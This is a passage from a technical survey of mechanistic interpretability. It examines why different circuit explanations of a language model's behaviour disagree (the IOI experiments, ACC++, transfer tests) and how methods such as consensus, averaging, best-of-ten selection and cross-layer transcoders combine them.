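Chen and colleagues looked for the greatest difference they could find between two circuits for the same task. They used DiscoGP, a method that gives every edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$ and turns it into a probability $\sigma(l_e)$ of keeping the edge. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers. After finding one circuit with edges $R$, they searched again with a penalty for reusing them:

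$$\text{loss}=F+\lambda_1 S+\lambda_2 C+\frac{\lambda_3}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

The term $F$ rewards correct answers when every edge outside the circuit is set to zero, and $S$ rewards small circuits. The completeness term $C$ rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model unable to do the task. The last term penalises overlap. $E$ is the set of all edges, and the $\lambda$'s set the weight of each term.

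On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Both predicted the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices of 5–11% and accuracies above 91%.

The penalty explains only part of the difference. Even without it, two IOI circuits from different random starting points had an index of 18.5%, so ordinary runs of the same method differ on most edges. Over 20 runs, all the circuits shared 20 edges without the penalty and 11 with it.

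A and B use many of the same heads and MLP blocks (the Jaccard index of their nodes is 64%) but connect them differently. Dissimilar circuits are easier to find when they only have to produce the right name. With another method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 6.4% under that requirement, but 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues regard the higher figure as only apparent stability. It could also mean that fewer circuits fit a more demanding description of the behaviour.

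#### Three edges that seem essential

A few edges might be essential to every circuit, even if most edges differ. Chen and colleagues intersected their IOI circuits until only 11 edges were left, and these still gave over 90% accuracy. They then tried every smaller circuit within these 11 and found a chain of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time on its own. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to a head in a late layer, and then to the output.

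Removing any one edge in the chain from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Since cutting one edge already breaks the chain, the second cut must damage something else, such as another route that uses the same edges.

Whether all three edges together are essential depends on how one defines the task. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They then searched again without these edges and found no circuit for IOI as a whole with accuracy above 80%. But when they separated prompts beginning "Mary and John" from those beginning "John and Mary", with John as the repeated name in both, they found small, accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three edges.

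The chain also does the task in an unusual way. Its only edge into the late head goes to the value input, which supplies the information that the head copies. No edge reaches the inputs that determine where the head attends, so when the chain runs on its own, the head attends equally to every position. The clearest remaining difference between the two names is that "John" appears twice. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of names it attends to, so the chain probably works by lowering the score of whichever name appears more often. In the full model, the same head can attend more to some positions than others, so the chain describes its normal role poorly.

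### Why so many circuits can fit

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that many circuits should be able to do the same task. They treat a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of separate contributions from its edges. Different contributions can add up to the same total, and when there are enough possible circuits, some of their totals must be nearly equal.

Suppose there are $n$ edges to choose from and a circuit contains $s$ of them. Let $D$ be the number of output scores to match across all prompts, and suppose no edge changes any score by more than $B$. Then:

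1. Every total lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Dividing this range into steps of size $\delta$ gives at most
$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$
combinations of rounded scores.
2. There are $\binom{n}{s}$ possible circuits. If this number is larger than $K$, at least two circuits must have the same combination, so each of their scores differs by at most $\delta$.
3. If the number of circuits is large enough compared with $K$, two of these matching circuits must also have little overlap.
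4. If the model's preferred answer leads every alternative by at least $\gamma$, a circuit whose scores are all within $\gamma/2$ of the model's gives the same answer.

Counting shows that two circuits have similar scores, but both could be wrong in the same way. To conclude that they are correct, the proof also assumes that their scores are close to the full model's. It further assumes that contributions add up, which is most plausible for small changes to the full model. But circuits A and B each leave out about 96% of the edges.

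The argument is also strongest for explanations of a single input and becomes weaker as the number of prompts grows. The proof counts one edge for each head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and $2^{156}\approx 9\times10^{46}$ possible circuits of any size. Suppose each prompt gives one score and a researcher can distinguish ten values of it. One prompt then allows only ten results, so vast numbers of circuits must match. But 47 prompts allow $10^{47}$ combinations of results, which is more than the number of circuits, so counting no longer guarantees a match. The graph in the experiments has 32,491 edges, and for circuits the size of A the guarantee would hold up to roughly 2,000 prompts.

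### Does the second circuit describe the model?

Chen and colleagues say that the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, rather than only taking over after damage. Their experiments show that A and B can each do the task when everything else is set to zero, but the model is never in that state during a normal run.

Removing A lowers accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and the rest of the model stay in place. If B were a complete second mechanism working alongside A, the model should still do the task without A.

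One possible reason is that both circuits need the 96 edges they share, in which case A and B are not independent, however little they overlap. Another is that other edges in the model overturn B's answer, much as part B overturned part A in the "Anna lost" example. B would then reproduce the answer only because the test had removed those edges. The search also makes this outcome more likely, because the completeness term rewards choosing A so that the rest of the model cannot do the task.

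Another problem is that the overlap penalty steers the optimiser away from the edges in A, even if the model relies on those most. With tens of thousands of edges to choose from, the optimiser may then find a combination that works in isolation but contributes little in the full model. To rule this out, researchers would have to restore other edges while keeping B, ideally in the most harmful combinations, as adversarial ablation does. Until then, A and B are strong evidence that a sufficient circuit need not be unique, but weak evidence that the model normally solves each prompt in two separate ways.

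*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct search for a second mechanism. In each of four models, the researchers found a small circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then removed the circuit's edges and ran EAP-IG again on the rest of the model. The new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour in any model. A larger backup, or one that only a different search could find, may still exist. But alternatives found by ordinary pruning need not be complete mechanisms that work without the original.

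### Small groups of neurons and the model's confidence

Yavuz could find alternatives without an overlap penalty, because a group of 12 neurons is small enough to test every subset. In the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that could change the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba" had four neurons in a Qwen model, eight in a Llama model and seven in a Gemma model. In Llama and Gemma, any two subsets of that size must overlap, because they are drawn from only 12 neurons. In Qwen, Yavuz confirmed by generating text that four of the four-neuron subsets produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons. These results show that a group can be larger than necessary, but not that subsets with no neurons in common can each change this answer.

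Disjoint subsets did appear for other riddles, in 3 of the 10 cases where the full group changed Qwen's answer, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Yavuz identified them by comparing the logits of the two answers and did not check them by generating text.

Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases when the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after the Qwen results were examined, and because the riddles also differed in other ways.

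Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 when patched. If the lead is 4, patching any five neurons changes the answer, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 7, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but only the first seems to have alternative explanations. The real effects were also fairly close to additive. Adding up the effects of single neurons, with one overall scaling factor, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets.

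If effects accumulate in this way, two disjoint subsets may each carry part of one signal spread over many neurons, rather than being two mechanisms. Some of the effect may not be specific to the intermediate answer. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from a different riddle, the right answer typically lost 85–92% of its lead, although those activations contained no information about the original riddle's intermediate answer.

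## Different explanations that reflect different computations

Explanations of two inputs from the same task can also differ because the model solved the task differently on each. When John is the giver in an IOI prompt, GPT-2 small answers "Mary" whether the prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" or "When John and Mary went to the store". Two studies using different methods suggest that the model identifies Mary differently in the two cases, but with many of the same attention heads.

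### Tracing why a head attends to a word

Most of the circuits described so far are lists of heads, MLP blocks and edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that also records what passes along each edge. It traces one prompt in a single forward pass and needs no corrupted prompt. It makes no random choices, so the same prompt and settings always give the same circuit.

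ACC++ explains attention weights. At each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information mainly from the tokens with high weights. Let $x_d$ be the residual stream at the attending token (the destination) and $x_s$ the residual stream at a token it may attend to (the source). The score is $x_d^\top\Omega x_s$, where the matrix $\Omega$ depends only on the head's learned parameters. ACC++ explains a high attention weight in four steps.

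1. It splits the score by direction. Singular value decomposition writes $\Omega$ as a sum of simple pieces, so that
$$x_d^\top\Omega x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s).$$
A term is large and positive when the destination vector lies along $u_k$ and the source vector along the matching direction $v_k$.
2. It splits the vectors by sender. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each term divides into one contribution per component. A sender together with a direction is a candidate *signal*.
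3. It scores each candidate by its effect on the attention weight. If candidate $i$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the score of token $j$, its importance is proportional to
$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is}-\sum_j p_j(t)\,c_{ij}\Big)dt,$$
where $p_j(t)$ is the weight on token $j$ when all scores are at a fraction $t$ of their full size.
4. It removes the most important candidates one at a time until the weight on the source falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. The removed candidates are the explanation.

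Suppose a head can attend to 20 tokens. One signal adds 4 to every token's score, and another adds 5 to the score of "Mary" alone. The head then puts 89% of its attention on "Mary". Removing the first signal does not change the attention, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the formula gives this signal an importance of zero. Removing the second signal lowers the attention on "Mary" to 5%, below the threshold of 12.5%, so the explanation consists of the second signal alone.

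The procedure starts from the heads that directly affect the answer's logit. It explains why each of these heads attended where it did, from both the destination's and the source's side, and then does the same for the heads that sent the signals. Because it keeps removing signals until the attention drops, redundant senders tend to end up in the explanation together. ACDC, by contrast, keeps one of two equivalent edges and deletes the other. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

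The method does not trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so its circuits have gaps. It also selects signals by their effect on attention, which may differ from their effect on the answer. However, Franco and colleagues found that interfering with the selected signals changed IOI performance more than interfering with random ones did.

To find out what the signals mean, they showed a language model the 40 passages that best matched each signal and asked it for a short description. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of these passages and 20 random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient, because a description passes if it fits the matching passages significantly more often than the random ones. The second model's median accuracy was only 60–70%, where guessing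 would give 50%.

### Clusters of circuits within one task

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. Each prompt names either the recipient first ("Mary and John") or the giver first ("John and Mary"). The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their signals. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar circuits.

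GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no visible difference. Pythia's circuits formed many smaller clusters that matched the wording. Gemma's circuits didn't cleanly match either name order or wording. The clusters tended to be less distinct when the researchers compared only edges, and even less distinct when they compared only heads and MLP blocks. Much of the difference between prompts is therefore in the signals.

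One of GPT-2's name movers, head (9,9), shows this most clearly. The researchers took the most typical circuit from each cluster, added up the signals arriving at each head and compared the totals by cosine similarity. For head (9,9), the similarity between the two name orders was negative on the destination side and near zero on the source side. The near-zero value matters because the attention score multiplies the two sides, so if both had only changed sign, the head would have been responding to the same match in both circuits.

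In the typical giver-first prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the matching signal at the final "to", and head (9,9) attends to "Kelly". The passages that best match one of these signals include code with paired variables such as ballX and ballY, which fits the description. This route would produce the wrong name in a recipient-first prompt, where head (9,9) receives more general signals about parallel structure.

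Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already seen this difference using sparse autoencoders and transcoders in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They compared two prompts with opposite name orders and found the same heads but "completely different SAE features". The model used a feature for a name that follows "and" when Mary came second, and a feature for the likely main topic of the text when she came first. Ge and colleagues warn that an analysis of particular inputs may not generalise. Their units were learned features, while those of Franco and colleagues came directly from the attention weights, so the agreement between the two studies is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

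Separate clusters can still reflect similar mechanisms. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues found that typical circuits for two wordings, "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station", were very similar. The main difference they describe is an extra step in the second, where a head attends to the last "to", perhaps because that sentence contains the word twice. In GPT-2, head (3,2) receives nearly the same destination signal in one name order as head (4,7) does in the other. Comparing lists of heads would show a difference here, although the information seems to be much the same.

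#### The same task in four languages

The researchers also traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, mostly the same heads and MLP blocks were active in every language. The circuits clustered first by name order, then by language within each order, so some signals seem to be common to all four languages and others specific to one.

More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Across language pairs, the distance between circuits correlated with grammatical distance ($r=0.83$) and with distance in the family tree of languages ($r=0.88$). But four languages give only six pairs, and three of the four are Romance languages, so the difference between English and the other three could produce a high correlation by itself. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. Some of the language-specific signals may also only reflect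 the different words in the prompts.

### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

If a model solves a task in two ways, a circuit found on the whole task may not reveal that there are two. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives an example in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was given a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found on the mix had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found on the box questions alone scored 0.60 on those but 0.12 on addition.

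Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit was therefore largely a combination of the other two, but one could not tell this from its high scores. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, or roughly 50,000, which is easily enough to include two mechanisms.

The effect depends partly on the search method. With EAP-IG, the mixed circuits kept at least moderate faithfulness on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and tasks. With the cruder EAP, two of nine combinations did not show the effect. In one of them, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the box questions.

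#### Variants of one task

The researchers then looked for different mechanisms within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by replacing the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y", or by asking about the last box in a list instead of the first. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others. If $C_i$ is the circuit for variant $i$, $D_j$ the test prompts for variant $j$, and $f$ the faithfulness, the shortfall from using the wrong circuit is

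$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j).$$

They resampled the test prompts to measure how much a circuit's score varied by chance on its own variant, which was typically up to 5.6 points. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the score fell short by more than this variation.

Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In all three models, the circuits for ordinary names and letter labels transferred in neither direction. In GPT-2, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit.

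These counts may overstate the number of real differences. The allowance for chance accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which can also change the result. Some failures were also narrow, and one of the seven pairs exceeded the allowance by only 0.6 points in one direction.

A transfer can also fail because a circuit is poor everywhere. The two name orders in GPT-2 are a good example:

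| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on recipient-first prompts | Faithfulness on giver-first prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient-first prompts | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Giver-first prompts | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The recipient-first circuit counts as failing on giver-first prompts, because 0.52 is far below 0.85, but it does nearly as well on them as on recipient-first prompts. The giver-first circuit does almost as well on recipient-first prompts as the circuit found on them. This test therefore gives little evidence of two mechanisms, although ACC++ found that head (9,9) receives very different signals in the two name orders. The results are compatible because keeping an edge keeps every signal that travels along it, so the same edges can carry different information for each order.

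#### Clusters as hypotheses

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping examples before searching for circuits, to find different mechanisms without knowing the variants in advance. The researchers scored every edge on each example, identified the edges that accounted for 99% of the total score, and clustered examples with similar sets of these edges. They then found a circuit for each cluster and tested it on new examples. As a control, they did the same with random groups.

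The clustering separated different tasks completely. In GPT-2, each of seven clusters contained only IOI prompts or only repeated sequences. The clustering also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions, though the researchers had told the algorithm how many groups to form.

The circuits gave weaker support. In four of the seven pairs of variants, circuits from different clusters clearly worked on different variants, but random groups also showed a boundary in two of those four. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers therefore treat a cluster as a hypothesis about a mechanism. The same caution applies to the clusters from ACC++, since similar traces could have many causes.

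### Shared signals behind very different prompts

Prompts can share part of their computation even when they differ by much more than the order of two names. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". A model's accuracy can depend heavily on which is used. On an antonym task, it varied by a factor of four between prompts.

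The researchers looked for heads whose output describes the task, which they call *lexical task heads*. They translated each head's output into the words it would make most likely and checked whether any of the top ten named the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks.

They then tested whether the shared heads send the same information. They took the heads' average activations on one kind of prompt and inserted them into a prompt that does not specify a task, such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though related tasks share some heads.

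The heads were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and strengthening them repaired some of the failures. This suggests that explanations can also differ misleadingly when a method keeps only parts above a threshold. Such a method might include a head on one prompt and omit it on another where the head had the same function but a weaker effect.

Other failures involved a different computation. One prompt included the example "Hwasong-6: North Korea", in which "North Korea" could be the missile's maker or its country. The model then answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, instead of its maker, "Dodge". Ambiguous prompts like this activated fewer heads for the intended task and activated heads for the competing task more strongly.

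The 73% overlap applies only to heads that Yang and colleagues selected because their outputs name the task. Inserting these heads' activations recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other parts of the model must also matter. Earlier work found that function vectors, another kind of task representation, come from mostly different heads for instructions than for examples. A model can thus share one stage of a computation between two prompts and handle another differently, as GPT-2 seems to do with the two name orders.

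### Telling a real difference from an apparent one

If the explanations for two groups of inputs involve different parts of the model, four checks can help show whether the model's computations also differ.

The researcher first repeats the extraction to see how much explanations vary when the computation should be the same. For a circuit found on many prompts, the researcher draws new prompts of the same kind. For a single prompt, running ACC++ again would give an identical circuit, so the researcher changes details that should not matter, such as names. If explanations differ as much within each group as between the groups, they provide no evidence of two mechanisms.

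In the study of task variants, circuits found on two halves of the same data had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, so the edges in these pairs differed only slightly more than the edges of circuits found by repeating the search. The median was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

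Low overlap between explanations of two models is hard to interpret without knowing how much repeated explanations of the same model overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports the effect of each of 1,024 heads at two training checkpoints, one of them sparse. The average Jaccard index between the two checkpoints' ten most important heads was 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance. The checkpoints may use different heads, or the effects of single heads may be too unstable to rank. Ranking the heads of one checkpoint twice, on different prompts, would help distinguish these possibilities.

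The next check is a transfer test in each direction:

| Result | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | The edges that differ are interchangeable | The same edges carry different signals |
| Only one transfers | One circuit contains most of the other | The other circuit is weak even on its own inputs |
| Neither transfers | The groups use different mechanisms | The circuits vary too much between searches |

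*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found mostly the first result for rare and common words. It found the third result in a control experiment on two rules known to use different parts.

An interchange intervention can then compare internal states directly. If the model still behaves correctly when a part's activation comes from the other group, the part sends interchangeable information in both groups. As in the copying experiments, a swap is informative only if it happens before the model has determined its answer. Averaging the activations over many prompts, as Yang and colleagues did, helps remove the specific answers. A failed swap suggests that the information differs, but the swap may instead have put the right information in the wrong place. In IOI, for example, the recipient's position changes with the name order.

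The researcher should also look inside the parts that both explanations name, because a head can receive and send many different signals. Two explanations can therefore agree on every head even if the model uses those heads differently. Comparing the directions or features can reveal such a difference, and swapping only those signals can show whether it matters for the behaviour. If the swap changes the answer, the agreement between the two lists of heads was misleading. For example, a list of heads could make naming a country's capital look much like naming its currency, even though activations from the currency prompts do not help the model to name the capital.

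## Combining explanations of single inputs into one account

Suppose a researcher has explained a model's answers to ten versions of the same question, and the explanations include some of the same parts of the model but differ on others. To combine them into one account of how the model answers, the researcher has to decide how to handle the differences. A consensus circuit keeps only the parts that enough explanations include. Other methods average the explanations, keep only the best one, express them all in the same vocabulary, or group parts that do similar things. Most of these methods also remove some of the evidence that the explanations disagreed.

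### Averaging over rephrasings

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked for the features that carry a particular fact. They edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, then compared attribution graphs from before and after the edit. Features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared from the graph, and features for Caesar and the papacy appeared. Because results from a single prompt are noisy, their software can also pool the comparison over several phrasings of the same fact.

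For each phrasing $p$, feature $i$ gets a score $\Phi_i(p)$, which is high if the edit greatly changed both the feature's activation and its influence on the answer. The software divides each score by the median for that phrasing, then combines the $m$ phrasings with a power mean:

$$M_i=\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

Friedman and Song offer two exponents. With $\rho=\tfrac12$, the mean rewards features that recur across phrasings, and with $\rho=2$ it rewards features that score highly on any one of them. Two invented features show the difference:

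| | Scores on four phrasings | Ordinary average | $\rho=\tfrac12$ | $\rho=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady feature | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-off feature | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

With $\rho=\tfrac12$, the one-off feature scores 0.25, because the square root of 4 is 2, the average of 2, 0, 0 and 0 is 0.5, and the square of 0.5 is 0.25. If the model recalls the fact differently on that one phrasing, this setting ranks the evidence far down the list. With $\rho=2$ the feature ranks first, but its score doesn't show that it was absent from the other three phrasings. Reporting both means would help, because they are equal when a feature scores the same on every phrasing and differ more as its scores become more uneven.

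The software also discards from the pooled list any feature whose activation rose after the edit on some phrasings and fell on others. Such a feature may be noise, or it may have different roles in different sentences. Either way, it is one of the clearest signs that the explanations disagree. Listing the discarded features separately would preserve this information with almost no extra work.

A feature that recurs may also have nothing to do with the fact. In a set of 25 edits to unrelated facts, Friedman and Song found one feature among the most changed in 12. It is located where the editing method changes the network, so they suspect that it tracks the edit itself. All phrasings of a fact share the same edit, so a feature like this could recur on every phrasing and score very well with $\rho=\tfrac12$. They released the pooling tool without evaluating it, and it is not clear which exponent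 gives the more useful list.

### Keeping the best of ten

Wu and Barez also use rephrasings, but only to generate ten candidate circuits for the original prompt, of which they keep the most faithful. Their bounded measure of faithfulness, normalised deviation faithfulness, is

$$\text{NDF}(C)=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q))-L(C(q))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}\right|,\,1\right),$$

where $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit, $q$ the prompt, $q'$ its corrupted version and $L$ a score such as the logit difference. If the model scores 3.5 on the prompt and 0 on the corrupted version, a circuit that scores 3.0 and one that scores 4.0 both have an NDF of 0.86. A circuit that scores 7 or more has an NDF of 0.

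In the "Anna lost" example, NDF gives {A} a 0 because {A} scores +3 where the model scores +1. {A, C} scores +5 and also gets a 0, even though it keeps giving the right answer whichever other parts a researcher puts back. NDF measures how close a circuit's output is to the model's, not whether the remaining parts are unimportant.

On MMLU, random circuits already score an NDF of 0.1–0.2, which makes the winning circuits' average of 0.6 less impressive. The corrupted prompts kept the four options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuits therefore show how the model connects the question with the options, but leave out processing it would do for any question with those options.

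Wu and Barez also tried averaging the edge scores over the ten versions, but this worked no better than using the original prompt alone. They suggest that averaging favours edges that matter to every version and may exclude edges that are crucial only to the original. Losing those edges is a problem if the aim is to explain one answer, though averaging over a whole dataset did help when they wanted one circuit for the IOI task.

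To test whether paraphrases help beyond supplying ten candidates to choose from, the researchers also generated candidates in other ways, such as adding random noise to the edge scores or swapping some of a circuit's edges for random ones. These candidates were sometimes good, but the paraphrases gave better results. The best of ten entirely random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. So the paraphrases seem to carry some information about how the model handles the original question.

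Keeping the best circuit, however, discards the other nine instead of reconciling all ten, and the chosen circuit only has to work on the original prompt. For one IOI prompt, 23 edges appeared in every circuit that Wu and Barez compared except the one from the original prompt. This suggests that the original prompt's scores missed something, but the pattern is visible only when the circuits are compared. Running the chosen circuit on the nine paraphrases would be a simple check of whether it explains the model's behaviour on more than one sentence.

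Choosing circuits by faithfulness is also risky. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several search methods 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and tested the resulting circuits on new prompts. Even between circuits of the same size from the same method, the more faithful one sometimes performed worse on the new prompts. In one setting, the average gap in such pairs was 11.75 percentage points. This average covers only those pairs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. If choosing by faithfulness on 100 prompts can select the worse circuit, choosing by faithfulness on one prompt presumably can too.

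### One dictionary for every prompt

Explanations are easier to compare if they all use the same vocabulary. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such a vocabulary for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with up to 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs from that layer onward. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

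Half is too low for explaining individual answers, so the researchers adapt the replacement model to each prompt. They add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values on that prompt.

| Same for every prompt | Different for each prompt |
|---|---|
| What each feature responds to | Which features are active, and how strongly |
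| What each feature adds to later layers | Attention patterns and scaling factors |
| | Error terms |

The resulting *local replacement model* matches the original model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, but only because the error terms correct every difference between the two. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may still use different mechanisms. When they perturbed a feature, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the similarity fell further in later layers.

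The frozen attention patterns limit how far graphs can be combined. A graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did, so comparing two graphs can't explain why the model attended to different words. In one example, Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and left out how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

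When attention isn't the main issue, the shared vocabulary allows some useful comparisons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then of the state containing Oakland. The graphs had the same shape, but one went through features for Texas and the other through features for California. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the two graphs describe the same mechanism with different contents, since features from one explanation had the predicted effect on the other prompt.

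However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published examples "existence proofs" and a biased sample. These successes can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

The features can also be too narrow to match across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. A plain comparison of the twelve graphs would therefore show disagreement about which feature produced the word, even if the differences hardly mattered. The researchers group related features by hand into *supernodes*, which restores the agreement but relies on their judgement about which differences to ignore.

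#### Weights that hold on every input

The transcoder's parameters are the same for every input, so they might provide a single account of the replacement model with no need to merge graphs. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* had already separated the connections between features into terms that depend on the input and terms that don't. In the cross-layer version, the direct influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is $a_sV_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on the prompt and $V_{st}$ is a *virtual weight* that is the same for every prompt.

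Unfortunately, the virtual weights are hard to read. Millions of features write to and read from one residual stream, so almost any two of them have some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. A large weight may therefore have no effect on anything the model does. To filter out this interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active $s$ is when $t$ is active:

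$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over many texts. Suppose every activation is either 0 or 1. A feature that is active on 80% of the tokens where $t$ is active, with a weight of 0.5, gets a corrected weight of 0.4. A feature with a weight of 10 that is active on only 0.1% of those tokens gets 0.01. The raw weights make the rare feature look 20 times as important as the common one, and the correction makes it 40 times less important.

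The corrected weights are easier to interpret, but they depend heavily on which features happen to be active together. The researchers compare a simpler version of the correction to averaging the attribution graphs of many tokens, so the correction can lose the same kind of information as any average. If $s$ always prevents $t$ from becoming active, the two are never active together and the corrected weight is zero, however strong the suppression. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people and things suppress features for "can't answer", which helps explain when the model answers a question and when it declines.

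Restricting the domain worked better. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". So a readable account of many inputs is possible, at least for a narrow and very regular task. For text in general, the researchers say their graphs are only "locally valid".

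A shared dictionary can also make explanations agree without making them right. Besides its toy result, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues saw a mild case on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides a loop-like exchange in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

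The dictionary may also fit worst on the prompts that matter most. After editing one fact in a model, Friedman and Song measured the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passed only through features, not error terms. This share, which ranges from 0 to 1, typically fell by about 0.3 on the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about similar facts. Someone who checked the dictionary only on average text would have missed this drop.

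### Grouping parts by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping that Anthropic's researchers did by hand. It makes an attribution graph for each prompt in a dataset, using the neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It then gives every neuron in a graph a profile, which lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next word.

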